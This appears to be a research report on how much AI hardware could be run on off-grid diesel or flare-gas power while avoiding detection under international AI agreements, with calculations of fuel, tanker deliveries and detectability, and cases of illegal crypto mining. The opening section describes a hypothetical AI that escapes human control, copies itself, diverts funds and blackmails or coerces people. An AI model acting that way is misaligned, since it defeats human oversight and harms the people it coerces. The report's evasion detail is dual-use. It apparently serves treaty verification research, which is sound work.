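# Off-Grid Power for Hidden AI Computing: Diesel, Stranded Gas and Solar

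## What is off-grid power, and how much of it does AI hardware need?

Off-grid power is electricity that a site generates for itself, with no operating connection to a public network. Remote mines, farms and islands have long relied on it. Computing sites have mostly bought their electricity from a utility. AI hardware draws a lot of power at nearly the same rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much more by day, so its load can stand out in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include monitoring power consumption. A site that made its own electricity would leave no utility record of its use. How much AI hardware, if any, could somebody hide this way?

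Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the main threat as a well-resourced government that signs a limit on AI training, sees an advantage in exceeding it, and does so in secret. Such a government could build an underground data center with off-grid power and pass it off as a mine or a civil engineering project, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Inspectors would struggle to find a hidden site with strong operational security, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

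Criminal and sanctioned groups get less attention. The main reason to include them is that, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the computing needed for dangerous capabilities may fall, and more actors could then violate an agreement. Lack of money would not stop all of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recounts that North Korea, which is under heavy sanctions, has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft.

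The same work considers an AI system that has escaped human control and uses these methods, copying itself into scattered data centers, diverting funds and blackmailing people. Scher and Thiergart sketch a similar story in which the copies run on rented servers. Neither account describes the system building a power plant, which would be a large further step. Software can order a generator, but somebody has to receive it, fuel it and change its oil. An AI system with its own off-grid site would need people it had hired, deceived or coerced, or robots good enough to replace them. This is by far the most speculative of the cases.

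### Off-grid, behind-the-meter, islanded and bridge power

The power industry uses these terms almost interchangeably. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, written for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) try to distinguish them by how a site connects to the grid.

The meter sits where the site's wires meet the grid's. Generators and batteries on the site's side of that point are behind the meter, whether or not the site also buys electricity. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of its own generation and the right to import 250 MW. It normally supplies itself, but if its whole plant fails at full load, it must find another 750 MW elsewhere or switch off that much equipment. An off-grid site has no grid connection to fall back on. A site that only exports its surplus is not off-grid either,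 because its circuits remain electrically tied to the grid through the plant and share the grid's frequency.

A site can be "islanded" temporarily. A grid-connected data center islands itself when it opens a breaker and runs on its own generators. Bridge power is electricity that a site generates for itself until the utility delivers a connection, after which the generators become a backup. Colossus 1, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, used bridge power.

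The difference matters to anyone looking for hidden hardware, because a utility knows about any site that has a meter or a connection request on file. Only an off-grid site can be unknown to every utility. Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3,000 MW of American computing capacity to run behind the meter by the end of 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how much computing is off-grid, let alone how much is hidden.

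### Units of power, fuel and cost

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A site that draws a constant one megawatt (MW) uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy every hour, or 8,760 MWh a year. The rest of this report compares diesel, gas and solar power using a reference site that draws a constant 1 MW for computers, cooling and everything else.

Real data centers use power less steadily. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they consume 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because some machines are idle or awaiting maintenance. An off-grid site needs enough generators to meet its peak demand, but its fuel use depends on the average. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore this difference for the reference site.

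Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity consumption divided by the amount that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.25, the reference site would supply 800 kilowatts (kW) to its computers, and the other 200 kW would go to cooling, lighting and losses in its electrical equipment. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.4 for AI data centers at full load, the average of two estimates, 1.35 and 1.44.

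Heat rate is the fuel energy a generator burns for each kilowatt-hour it produces, so a lower figure is better. One kilowatt-hour equals 3.6 megajoules, so a generator that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity has a heat rate of 9 megajoules (about 8,530 British thermal units) per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the reference site would burn about 79,000 gigajoules of fuel a year.

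To compare a cheap generator that burns costly fuel with an expensive solar array that burns none, analysts use the levelized cost of electricity (LCOE). It spreads every cost over every megawatt-hour:

LCOE = (Σ (Iₜ + Mₜ + Fₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ) ÷ (Σ Eₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ)

Here Iₜ is the investment in year t, Mₜ the cost of operation and maintenance, Fₜ the cost of fuel, and Eₜ the electricity delivered, in MWh. The discount rate r makes later spending count for less, and the sums run over the life of the system.

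As an invented example, suppose a plant for the reference site costs $1 million to build and $1.5 million a year to fuel and maintain. Over ten years at a discount rate of 8 percent, its LCOE is about $188 per MWh, of which only $17 covers construction. For a solar system, nearly all of the cost comes at the start. One weakness of LCOE is that it treats all megawatt-hours as equal. A system that fails one day in ten can have a lower LCOE than one that never fails, but an owner whose AI chips would sit idle during outages may well prefer the more reliable system.

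### From chip to megawatt

The Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, is still the usual unit for counting AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines an H100-equivalent as an amount of hardware with the peak performance of one H100.

NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum draw of 10.2 kW for a DGX H100, a server that holds eight H100 chips, or 1.275 kW per chip. The chip itself uses about 0.7 kW of that, and the processors, memory, fans and other parts of the server use the rest. NVIDIA's largest standard installation of this type connects 127 servers, which hold 1,016 chips in total, and the servers alone can draw 1.3 MW.

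How many H100s the reference site can run depends on what one adds to the 1.275 kW, or leaves out:

- Koopmanschap and Barten round to 1 kW a chip, which gives 1,000 chips.
- The server's full rating, with nothing for cooling, gives 784.
- The rating plus 20 percent for cooling and losses, the low end of the overhead that Epoch AI reports for large AI sites, gives about 650.

A reasonable range for a 1 MW site is therefore 650 to 1,000 chips, though the number falls to 560 with the full-load PUE of 1.4. But servers rarely draw their maximum for long, so an operator who is short of power could install more chips than the ratings allow and limit their draw.

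Newer hardware draws far more power per rack. A row of eight Nvidia GB200 racks, with 576 chips in total, needs 1.2 MW according to NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, which would overload the reference site. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor now in full production, GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 240 kW for a rack of 72 chips. At that maximum, three racks with cooling at a PUE of 1.4 would use the reference site's whole megawatt.

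Those three racks hold 216 Rubin chips, which do about as much computing as 870 H100s. NVIDIA rates one Rubin chip at 4 quadrillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for training, while an H100 performs about 1 quadrillion. NVIDIA's own design for a 100 MW site fits more chips per megawatt. It has 40,000 Rubin chips, or 400 per megawatt, equivalent to 1,600 H100s. The design depends on power-management technology that NVIDIA says allows up to 40 percent more chips on the same power supply. This is a vendor's best case, and a small improvised site would be unlikely to match it.

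So 1 to 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent is a fair range for H100s and somewhat cautious for the newest machines. The table applies that range to sites of four sizes, each running at full power all year. It converts power to numbers of homes using Scher and Thiergart's estimate that 6 MW equals the use of about 5,500 American homes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Energy in a year | Comparable load |
|---|---|---|---|
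| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | 880–1,310 MWh | 90–140 US homes, or a mid-size commercial building |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | 8,760–13,100 MWh | 900–1,400 US homes |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | 87,600–131,000 MWh | 9,000–14,000 US homes |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 876,000–1.3 million MWh | Two or three cities the size of Albany, New York |

### What each size can do

Running a model takes much less hardware than training one. A hundred H100-equivalents have 7 or 8 terabytes of fast memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2.5, occupies about one terabyte if each parameter takes a byte. Even the smallest site in the table could therefore run several copies of a large modern model at once.

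The training limits in the proposed agreements indicate how much hardware a hidden site would need to break them. The strictest limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list, from a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If each H100-equivalent sustains 40 percent of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hundred would reach that limit in nine and a half months and a thousand in one month. At the same rate, ten thousand would take a month to reach 10²⁵ operations, the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The loosest bans, from Miotti and colleagues and from Aguirre, begin at 10²⁷ operations, which 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach in nine and a half months. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and draw about 20 kW.

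A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have far less computing capacity than the leading AI data centers. The largest had that much in mid-2024, and Epoch AI projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

The hardware also wouldn't have to be in one place. Developers are learning to train a single model across distant sites, and Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. They argue that even if the split made training 30 percent more expensive, a state bent on evasion could easily bear the cost. Each site would need about 6 MW. The state would then have to build 20 fairly small power plants, which may be easier to hide than one large plant, but many more people would know about them.

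The power needed for a given amount of computing also falls over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a job that needs 10 MW today would need 1 MW in five years. Nvidia's specifications suggest slower progress in 16-bit arithmetic, where one H100-equivalent requires roughly 1.5 kW with the H100 and between 0.6 and 1.2 kW with Rubin. In 8-bit arithmetic, which developers increasingly use, a Rubin chip does the work of about nine H100s, and the gain is much closer to the estimate.

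## What would it take to run AI hardware on diesel?

Diesel is the most familiar way to supply a megawatt of power in a place without a grid. Dealers rent out complete generators, the fuel keeps in an ordinary steel tank, and mechanics in most countries know the engines. Diesel is awkward because a constant load consumes so much of it.

### How a diesel generator works

A diesel generator set is a piston engine and an alternator on one shaft. In each cylinder, a piston compresses air to about a fifteenth of its volume, which makes the air hot enough to ignite the diesel that an injector then sprays in. The burning gas pushes the piston down, which turns the crankshaft. The crankshaft spins an electromagnet inside the alternator, and this induces a current in the windings around it. The speed of the shaft sets the frequency of the electricity. Most large sets produce 50 hertz at 1,500 revolutions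 a minute and 60 hertz at 1,800. When the computers draw more power, the alternator becomes harder to turn and the engine starts to slow, so a governor feeds it more fuel until it returns to the right speed.

The *Generator set data sheet* (2015) from Cummins, an American engine manufacturer, covers one of the company's larger sets, an 18-cylinder machine that weighs 18 tonnes. The sheet lists outputs of 2,400 kW standby, 2,200 kW prime and 1,680 kW continuous. The standby rating is for a varying load while a normally reliable utility supply is down. The prime rating allows a varying load for unlimited hours, and the continuous rating allows a constant load for unlimited hours. AI hardware with no grid connection needs the continuous rating, the lowest of the three.

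The engine is the same in all three cases, and only the strain on it differs. The burning gas exerts an average pressure on the pistons of 2,613 kilopascals at the standby rating and 1,813, or 31 percent less, at the continuous rating. More pressure means more fuel burned per stroke, more heat, and heavier loads on the bearings and valves. An engine can tolerate this for a few dozen hours a year, but it would wear out early if it ran for all 8,760.

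The gap between standby and continuous ratings varies by model. A data sheet from Caterpillar, another American manufacturer, lists one set at 1,000 kW standby and 800 kW continuous, and a slightly larger version at 1,120 kW and 965 kW. Somebody who bought the first set for the reference site because of its standby rating would be 200 kW short. Without any spare machine, the site needs a standby rating of about 1,250 kW at that set's ratio, or about 1,430 kW at the ratio of the big Cummins set.

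Cummins' *Power Generation Global Product Guide* also lists a "Data Center Continuous" rating, which is 2,200 kW for a set with an ordinary continuous rating of 1,980 kW. Data centers usually buy diesel sets as a backup to the grid, so an owner who meant to run one all year would be safer using the lower figure.

A generator set of about this size is easy enough to move. *XQ1140 T4 Final*, a page from the Caterpillar dealer Thompson Machinery, lists a rental unit with a prime rating of 910 kW. The unit weighs just under 23 tonnes and is 12.2 meters long and 2.4 meters wide, roughly the dimensions of a 40-foot shipping container.

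### How much fuel a kilowatt-hour takes

Manufacturers publish fuel consumption in litres or gallons an hour, and dividing by the output gives litres per kilowatt-hour. A 1,000 kW Caterpillar generator burns 272.1 litres an hour at full load, or 0.27 litres per kWh, according to the data sheet from the dealer Woodstock Power (2019). Caterpillar (2009) gives 281.4 litres an hour for another 1,000 kW generator. *Technical Submittal* (Crampton, 2022) reproduces the data sheet for a much smaller Cummins generator, which burns slightly less per kWh than either. The table compares several generators at full and half load.

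| Data sheet | Rating | Litres per kWh, full load | Litres per kWh, half load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins | 2,400 kW standby | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Cummins | 1,680 kW continuous | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Crampton | 400 kW prime | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Thompson Machinery | 910 kW prime | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Caterpillar | 1,000 kW standby | 0.28 | 0.30 |

All five generator sets burn between 0.25 and 0.28 litres per kWh at full load, even though the largest has six times the output of the smallest. A litre of diesel contains about 36 megajoules, so 0.27 litres per kWh is a heat rate of 9.7 megajoules per kWh, or an efficiency of 37 percent. Most of the remaining energy leaves as heat through the exhaust and the radiator.

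A diesel generator burns more fuel per kilowatt-hour at part load because friction, pumps and the cooling fan take nearly as much energy as at full load. An owner who wants protection against a breakdown could split a 1 MW load between two of the 1,000 kW Caterpillar sets, so that one is already running if the other fails. Together they would burn 304 litres an hour, 8 percent more than one set carrying the load alone.

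Diesel generators are also less efficient at part load, so when the computers are less busy, fuel use falls by less than power output. According to Woodstock Power's figures, cutting a 1,000 kW generator from full load to three-quarters load reduces its fuel use by 22 percent.

### Tankers and tanks

At 0.27 litres per kWh, the reference site burns 270 litres an hour, 6,480 litres a day and about 2.4 million litres a year. A large road tanker carries around 30,000 litres, so the site would need a delivery every four or five days, or 79 a year. The most efficient generator set in the table would burn about 6,000 litres a day and the least efficient about 6,750, which barely changes the delivery schedule.

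Fuel use rises in proportion to power. The next table also shows how much fuel a site must store to run for a week or a month without a delivery.

| Site | Fuel per day | Fuel per year | 30,000-litre tankers | 7 days' storage | 30 days' storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | 650 litres | 240,000 litres | One every 46 days | 4,500 litres | 19,000 litres |
| 1 MW | 6,500 litres | 2.4 million litres | One every 4.6 days | 45,000 litres | 194,000 litres |
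| 10 MW | 65,000 litres | 24 million litres | 2.2 a day | 454,000 litres | 1.9 million litres |
| 100 MW | 650,000 litres | 237 million litres | 22 a day | 4.5 million litres | 19.4 million litres |

At 100 MW, a tanker would have to arrive every 67 minutes around the clock, or every 28 minutes if the site took deliveries for only ten hours a day. Storage needs grow just as fast. A month's fuel for the reference site would fill about three 40-foot shipping containers. For 10 MW, it would fill a round tank 10 meters high and 16 meters across. For 100 MW, a tank of the same height would be 50 meters across, a size found at oil depots.

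Supplying enough diesel is hardly a problem for clusters smaller than those in the table. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for clusters of more than 16 H100s. Running 16 H100s takes only about 130 litres a day, less than one standard oil drum, though a small engine would probably use a bit more.

A training run takes a fixed number of operations, so it needs the same amount of fuel whether a small site runs for a long time or a large one finishes quickly. A thousand H100-equivalents would take a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest of the proposed limits, and would use between 190,000 and 280,000 litres of diesel, or six to nine tankers. A run of 10²⁷ operations, where the loosest bans begin, would take a thousand times as much, or more than 6,000 tankers.

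These two cases call for different kinds of monitoring. The fuel for the smaller run could already be in the tank when the run starts, so watching the road for fuel deliveries during that month might reveal nothing. Stockpiling enough fuel for the larger run would require building a fuel terminal first.

### Which sites would stand out in the fuel trade?

A site's diesel use is harder to notice where its neighbors already burn a lot of diesel. Many places generate their electricity from diesel, and rough figures are enough to compare a site's consumption with theirs.

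Off-grid mobile phone towers are among the smallest users. A tower that draws 3 kW needs roughly 20 litres a day, or somewhat more if its engine runs at light load, so the reference site would burn about as much fuel as 330 towers. A national tower company might easily buy that much, but it would spread the fuel over hundreds of places, and a delivery driver would remember a single stop that took a whole tanker.

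Neighborhood generators are closer in size to the reference site. In Lebanon, where the state utility has often supplied only a few hours of electricity a day, generator owners sell power by subscription to nearby homes and shops. Private companies in Somalia built whole town networks on diesel, and private generators spread in Yemen after war damaged the public supply. Such a business could plausibly use the 400 kW set in Crampton's submittal, which burns 2,500 litres a day at full load. The reference site would use as much fuel as two or three of these sets. In a city with hundreds of generators, a fuel merchant would have little reason to wonder about one more customer of that size. A 10 MW site would be equivalent to 26 of these generators at one address, which is much harder to explain.

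Military and United Nations bases also often run on diesel. If a base uses one kilowatt per resident, the reference site would double the generator fuel used by a base of 1,000 people and increase that of a base of 10,000 by a tenth. A military base might also suit a government that is hiding hardware because an army can buy, move and account for its own fuel, so no civilian supplier has to see the total.

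People can run 10 MW on diesel even in very difficult places, such as remote mines. Some mines in northern Canada receive most of a year's supplies over winter roads that cross frozen lakes and stay open for about two months. If a mine with a 10 MW load had to bring in all its generator fuel this way, it would need nearly 800 tankers in 60 days, or 13 a day. To last until the next winter, it would also need tanks for almost 20 million litres, as much as a 100 MW site burns in a month. Haul trucks and excavators would need additional diesel.

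The first section raised the possibility that a government might disguise a data center as a mine. One extra megawatt at a real 10 MW mine would be hard to detect from fuel use, since the mine's own consumption could easily vary by that much. Ten extra megawatts would double the fuel its generators burn. A sham 10 MW mine would need as many fuel deliveries as a real one but produce nothing, and an inspector who knew the industry could compare its deliveries with its output.

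The diesel purchases of a 0.1 MW site would blend into nearly any local fuel trade, and those of a 1 MW site into that of a city full of generators, a large base or a working mine. In a farming valley with no other big buyer, though, even a 1 MW site might be the local supplier's largest customer. A 10 MW site needs a real or pretended industry around it. A 100 MW site supplied by road would dominate the fuel trade almost anywhere. On the coast, it could take deliveries by sea instead, but it would then need a berth and a terminal. A small tanker ship carrying 5,000 tonnes would supply it for nine days.

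National statistics are much less likely to reveal any of these sites. The United States burns roughly 600 million litres of diesel and heating oil a day, and a 100 MW site would add about 0.1%. Splitting the hardware across several sites also makes each one harder to detect locally. Each of the 20 6-MW sites that Scher and Thiergart imagine would need about 1.3 tankers a day. An analyst would spot the combined 26 tankers a day only if they already knew which deliveries to add up.

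### What illegal cryptocurrency miners do instead

Cryptocurrency miners run computers day and night, some want to stay hidden, and police have raided thousands of their sites. If diesel were a good way to power hidden computers, we might expect to find miners using it.

Few, if any, illegal cryptocurrency mines running on diesel are well documented. The nearest parallel used natural gas. Mugglehead reports that a company then called Link Global installed four 1.25 MW gas generators near a residential area north of Edmonton, Alberta, to power its mining computers. Ten households complained about the noise, and the provincial utilities commission opened an investigation. The company eventually had to pay more than $400,000 in penalties and legal expenses over several unapproved sites.

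Illegal miners in the reported cases usually steal electricity from the grid. The best figures are from Malaysia, where the national utility has lost $1.1 billion worth of power to illegal miners since 2020 and found 13,827 premises that it suspected of mining, according to an energy ministry statement reported by The Standard. DW dates these losses to the period up to August 2025. The average loss is about $80,000 per site. The theft has continued since then, and Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports losses of about $175 million a year, at four ringgit to the dollar. Police have seized more than 75,000 machines and arrested 629 people since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026).

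Most of these operations seem to be small. Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes four rented premises in the Malaysian state of Johor, where 71 machines, about 18 per site, had run for about a month before police raided them in July 2026. The average is almost the same in Dagestan, a Russian republic in the North Caucasus. Caucasian Knot's *Energy workers discovered an illegal mining farm in Dagestan* reports that energy workers and police there had found 52 illegal farms and seized 958 devices since the start of the year. The latest farm had 18 devices and was on the grid.

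A modern Bitcoin machine draws about 3 kW, so 18 of them need about 54 kW, enough for 36 to 54 H100-equivalents. Malay Mail reports estimated combined losses of RM34,000 a month at two houses that Malaysian inspectors visited in Kuantan. At an assumed price of RM0.50 per kWh, that is a constant draw of about 47 kW per house. Hardware on that scale could run a large AI model, but training one would be slow, since 50 H100-equivalents would take 19 months to perform 10²⁴ operations.

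Some miners get their electricity by running a cable around the meter, and others tamper with the meter itself. A man in the Ukrainian city of Zhytomyr fitted his meter with a device that let him stop it from recording by remote control. According to Ukraine's Prosecutor General's Office (*The organizer of the mining farm "cheated" electricity for UAH 2.3 million*), he had 90 kW of equipment and took more than 365,000 kWh between October 2024 and June 2025. Corruption also helps miners get electricity. The Insider (2024), an investigative outlet, sent a reporter to Dagestan and found illegal mines that benefited corrupt officials.

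Where the state subsidizes electricity, miners can profit without stealing it, and this has attracted them to Libya and Iran. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) cites a senior official at Iran's power company who put mining at nearly 2,000 MW, about 5 percent of the country's consumption. The company was short of power at the time and may have had an incentive to blame miners, so the figure deserves some caution. If the figure is right, supplying the same load with diesel would take about 430 tankers a day.

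Cryptocurrency miners in the mountains of Puebla, in central Mexico, chose a remote site but still used the grid. Police raided the site, in the municipality of Tlaola, in September 2026. *Hidden crypto farm in Mexican mountains puts spotlight on cartel funding*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes 300 graphics processors and eight satellite antennas in a building about two kilometers from the nearest village. Mexican authorities suspected that the electricity came from a nearby hydroelectric dam. The noise and heavy power use led police to the site, and an official quoted in Mexico News Daily's *Authorities seize 300 computers from cryptomining farm siphoning power from Puebla grid* said that discovering a large power line connection helped.

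Two months later, the authorities used drones with thermal cameras to find another site about four kilometers away. Aristegui Noticias' *Desmantelan otra granja de criptomonedas en la Sierra Norte de Puebla* (2026) cites local media reports that its transformer was connected directly to the public medium-voltage network, with no meter. It also reports 1,032 machines at the September site, many more than Reuters did, so the size of that operation is unclear. At both sites, the operators had arranged their own satellite links but apparently preferred an illegal grid connection to a generator.

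### Would an AI operator make the same choice?

Electricity is bitcoin miners' biggest cost, so they have a strong reason to avoid diesel that an AI operator may not share. The Business Times cites a University of Cambridge estimate that mining one bitcoin costs nearly $45,000, against a price of around $78,000. Stealing the electricity removes most of that cost, while buying diesel at ordinary prices would raise it above the value of the coin. For an AI operator, the chips cost far more than the power. The absence of diesel mines therefore mostly reflects the price of bitcoin and is weak evidence about whether a generator could run AI hardware.

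Mining is also easier to divide. Each machine works almost independently and needs only a modest internet connection, so a gang can put 18 in one house and 18 in the next. Training a large model normally requires fast links among all the chips, which favors a single site. An operator with 1,000 H100s would have to steal a megawatt or more at one point on the grid, about 20 times as much as a typical illegal mine takes. Running many separate copies of a finished model is more like mining and could be spread over ordinary buildings.

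Most known mines are on the grid, partly because utilities are the ones looking for them. Malaysia has installed meters on its local transformers, which let the utility compare the power entering a street with the power that customers pay for. Together with smart meters, these raised the number of detected power theft cases of all kinds from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, according to Malay Mail's *Surge in power theft cases reflects better tech, not more crime* (2026). They would not detect a mine that runs on its own generator. Some diesel mines may therefore exist unreported, though the economics make it unlikely that there are many.

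Criminals with a few dozen chips would probably steal grid power, as the miners did. Stolen power is cheaper than diesel and needs no deliveries, and thousands of people have managed to set it up. The risk is that the utility will notice, which took a month in Johor and most of a year in Zhytomyr. An operator who needed to run for longer than that, or needed much more power, would have a reason to consider generators.

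A government that owns the utility, or can order it to keep quiet, could power a hidden site from the grid and falsify the records. Diesel would make sense if the government expected foreign inspectors to examine those records or didn't trust the utility's staff to keep the secret.

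## Can gas that oil fields burn off power AI hardware?

A computing site at an oil field can get its fuel through a short pipe instead of depending on tankers, as a diesel site does. Many oil wells also produce natural gas, which their owners burn on the spot because they cannot sell it. Several companies have already used this gas to run computers beside the wells, mostly to mine bitcoin.

### Why oil producers burn gas

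Oil underground contains dissolved gas, which bubbles out as the oil rises and the pressure falls. Engineers call this associated gas. Oil can leave a remote well in a truck, but gas at ordinary pressure takes up about a thousand times as much space as oil with the same energy, so it normally leaves by pipeline. A well owner without a pipeline can pump the gas back underground, stop producing oil, or flare the gas, which means burning it at the top of a tall pipe. Flaring is usually the cheapest option.

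Gas is stranded when there is no economic way to get it to a buyer, and it may stay stranded for days or decades. Cavness gives several examples in *A New Technology For Flare Mitigation*, a March 2021 presentation to North Dakota legislators. Rough terrain in the state's badlands hinders pipelines, and some landowners refuse to let them cross their land. Companies drill exploratory wells before they know whether a pipeline would be profitable. Other wells have a pipeline but can't use it when a compressor breaks down or the processing plant is full.

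The World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) attributes most flaring to weak regulation, a shortage of capital and missing pipelines, since the equipment for using the gas is mature and widely available.

### From the well to the computers

The mixture from the well first enters a separator, a steel vessel where water sinks, oil floats on it and gas collects above both. The gas then passes through a scrubber, which catches leftover droplets, and continues to the flare.

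Crusoe, the best-known company in this business, tapped the line between the scrubber and the flare. According to Cavness, one of its founders, the well's operator only had to provide a valve and a simple pipe fitting. Crusoe brought a generator on a trailer or skid, a transformer and a container of computers, and set up a satellite antenna. Installation took four to nine days. A standard package used 300,000 cubic feet of gas a day and occupied a plot of 50 by 75 feet.

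The generator has a reciprocating engine much like the diesel engines in the previous section, except that a spark plug ignites the fuel. The flare stays in place, so if the engine stops, the gas goes back there and the well can keep producing oil. A breakdown therefore costs the oil company almost nothing, but the computers lose power unless the site has another source.

### What raw gas does to an engine

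The gas piped to homes is mostly methane. Raw associated gas also contains heavier hydrocarbons such as propane and butane, along with water vapor, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and sometimes hydrogen sulfide.

The heavier hydrocarbons cause knock. Normally, a flame spreads outward from the spark plug. Propane and butane ignite more easily than methane, so pockets of the mixture can explode before the flame reaches them, and the shock can damage the pistons. Engine makers rate a gas by its methane number, which is 100 for pure methane and lower for gas that knocks more readily. An engine has to run at reduced power on gas with a low methane number. If an engine could deliver 1 MW on pipeline gas but lost a fifth of its output on raw gas, the reference site would be 200 kW short.

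Some of the heavier hydrocarbons also condense as the gas cools, and droplets that get into the cylinders wash away the lubricating oil. Hydrogen sulfide forms acids that corrode metal, and it is poisonous to anyone working nearby. Carbon dioxide and nitrogen do less harm but dilute the fuel.

The composition can also change from week to week, which upsets the balance of fuel and air. To predict how much energy will pass through a given valve, engineers use the Wobbe index:

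W = H / √d

Here H is the heating value of the gas and d is its density relative to air. If the index rises and the valve doesn't move, the engine gets too much fuel. Modern controls can correct for modest changes, but as Holbrook and colleagues point out, gas outside an engine's limits can force the engine to run at lower output.

Treating the gas solves much of this. *Capturing economic and social value from hydrocarbon gas flaring and venting* (Romsom and McPhail, 2021) describes membrane units that remove water, acid gases and heavy hydrocarbons. They have no moving parts and can work unattended. One unit cost $450,000 and handled 300,000 cubic feet a day, somewhat more than the reference site needs. It allowed an engine to burn field gas instead of diesel and paid for itself in ten months.

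### How much gas makes a megawatt

A gas engine of about this size burns roughly 9,500 British thermal units (Btu) for each kilowatt-hour, an efficiency of 36 percent. Over a day, the reference site would therefore need:

1,000 kW × 24 hours × 9,500 Btu = 228 million Btu

Pipeline gas contains about 1,030 Btu per cubic foot, so the site would burn 221,000 cubic feet a day, or about 6,300 cubic meters. Raw gas is often richer. Crusoe based one emissions estimate on gas with about 1,500 Btu per cubic foot. Gas that rich would cut the volume to 152,000 cubic feet a day, if the engine could tolerate it.

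A large commercial contract implies nearly the same result. DiChristopher and Staines (2026) report for S&P Global that the pipeline company Energy Transfer has agreed to supply 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, from the end of 2026, to Nexus Hubbard, an AI campus under development in central Texas. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that this would run about 750 MW of the engines the campus has ordered. That is 200,000 cubic feet a day per megawatt, or about 8,600 Btu per kilowatt-hour with ordinary pipeline gas, which is plausible for large modern engines.

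Romsom and McPhail use a figure of 360,000 cubic feet of gas a day per megawatt, which implies an efficiency of only 22 percent. A small, lightly loaded generator might be that inefficient, but a well-matched engine should do better, so the estimates below use 220,000 cubic feet.

### Why the computers have to move

Shale wells produce a great deal at first and then decline quickly. The fractures near the well drain within months, and after that the oil and gas have to seep through very tight rock. Petroleum engineers often describe the fall with a hyperbolic curve:

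q(t) = q₀ / (1 + bDt)^(1/b)

Here q₀ is the initial output, D is the initial rate of decline and b controls how quickly the decline slows. With b = 1 and D = 2.33 a year, output is down 70 percent after one year and 82 percent after two. Oil wells drilled in the early 2010s in the Bakken, the shale formation in North Dakota and Montana where Crusoe did most of its early work, declined about this fast on average. The table applies the curve to a well that initially produces a million cubic feet of gas a day.

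| Time since start | Gas per day (cubic feet) | Power it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 4.5 MW |
| 6 months | 462,000 | 2.1 MW |
| 1 year | 300,000 | 1.4 MW |
| 18 months | 222,000 | 1.0 MW |
| 2 years | 176,000 | 0.8 MW |
| 3 years | 125,000 | 0.6 MW |
| 5 years | 79,000 | 0.4 MW |

The well could supply the reference site for 18 months, but the site would use only about half of the gas produced in that time, and the rest would still be flared. With 4.5 MW of generators, the owner could use all the gas produced on the first day, but two-thirds of the generators would be idle within a year. Crusoe used small units and trucked them to another well when the gas ran low.

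The table's figures are somewhat pessimistic for gas, which tends to decline more slowly than oil in the Bakken. Producers also drill several wells from one spot, so a new well can make up for the decline of the others. But a cluster of good wells can also justify building a pipeline, which would end the supply of spare gas. American flaring fell by 7 percent in 2025, in large part because a new pipeline opened in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico.

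Outside shale, a flare can last much longer. Romsom and McPhail say short-lived gas streams last six months to five years, but note that many older oil fields produce more gas as their pressure drops. In The Examination's *Companies are burning off more gas from oil fields* (2026), a Nigerian campaigner describes flares that have burned for decades. A computing site beside such a flare might never need to move.

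### Crusoe's seven years in the oil fields

Chase Lochmiller and Cully Cavness founded Crusoe in 2018 and named their system Digital Flare Mitigation. According to a 2020 announcement on Business Wire, the system let oil companies get rid of gas that regulators wanted them to stop flaring, at little or no cost and sometimes with a little extra revenue. Crusoe got cheap fuel, which it used to mine bitcoin.

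By March 2021 it had 38 systems in North Dakota, Montana, Wyoming and Colorado, and more than 25 field staff. Cavness was speaking to the legislators in support of a tax credit of up to $6,000 per well per month, because many oil companies would not pay even for the pipework and site preparation without a quick return. He put the state's flaring at 200 to 500 million cubic feet a day. If all 38 systems had been standard packages running at full capacity, they would have consumed between 2 and 6 percent of that.

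Crusoe raised $128 million in April 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe launches service to convert wasted gas flare energy to computing*, and announced another $505 million a year later. It also expanded to Argentina. By March 2025 it had deployed more than 425 modular data centers totaling over 250 MW, or about 0.6 MW each, according to Crusoe (2025). Data Center Dynamics puts its generating capacity at more than 270 MW.

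Crusoe says that these systems kept nearly 22 billion cubic feet of gas out of flares. At 220,000 cubic feet per megawatt per day, that much gas would run 250 MW for about 400 days, or longer if the gas were richer, but the business is seven years old. A good part of the fleet must therefore have arrived late, stood idle or run on other gas.

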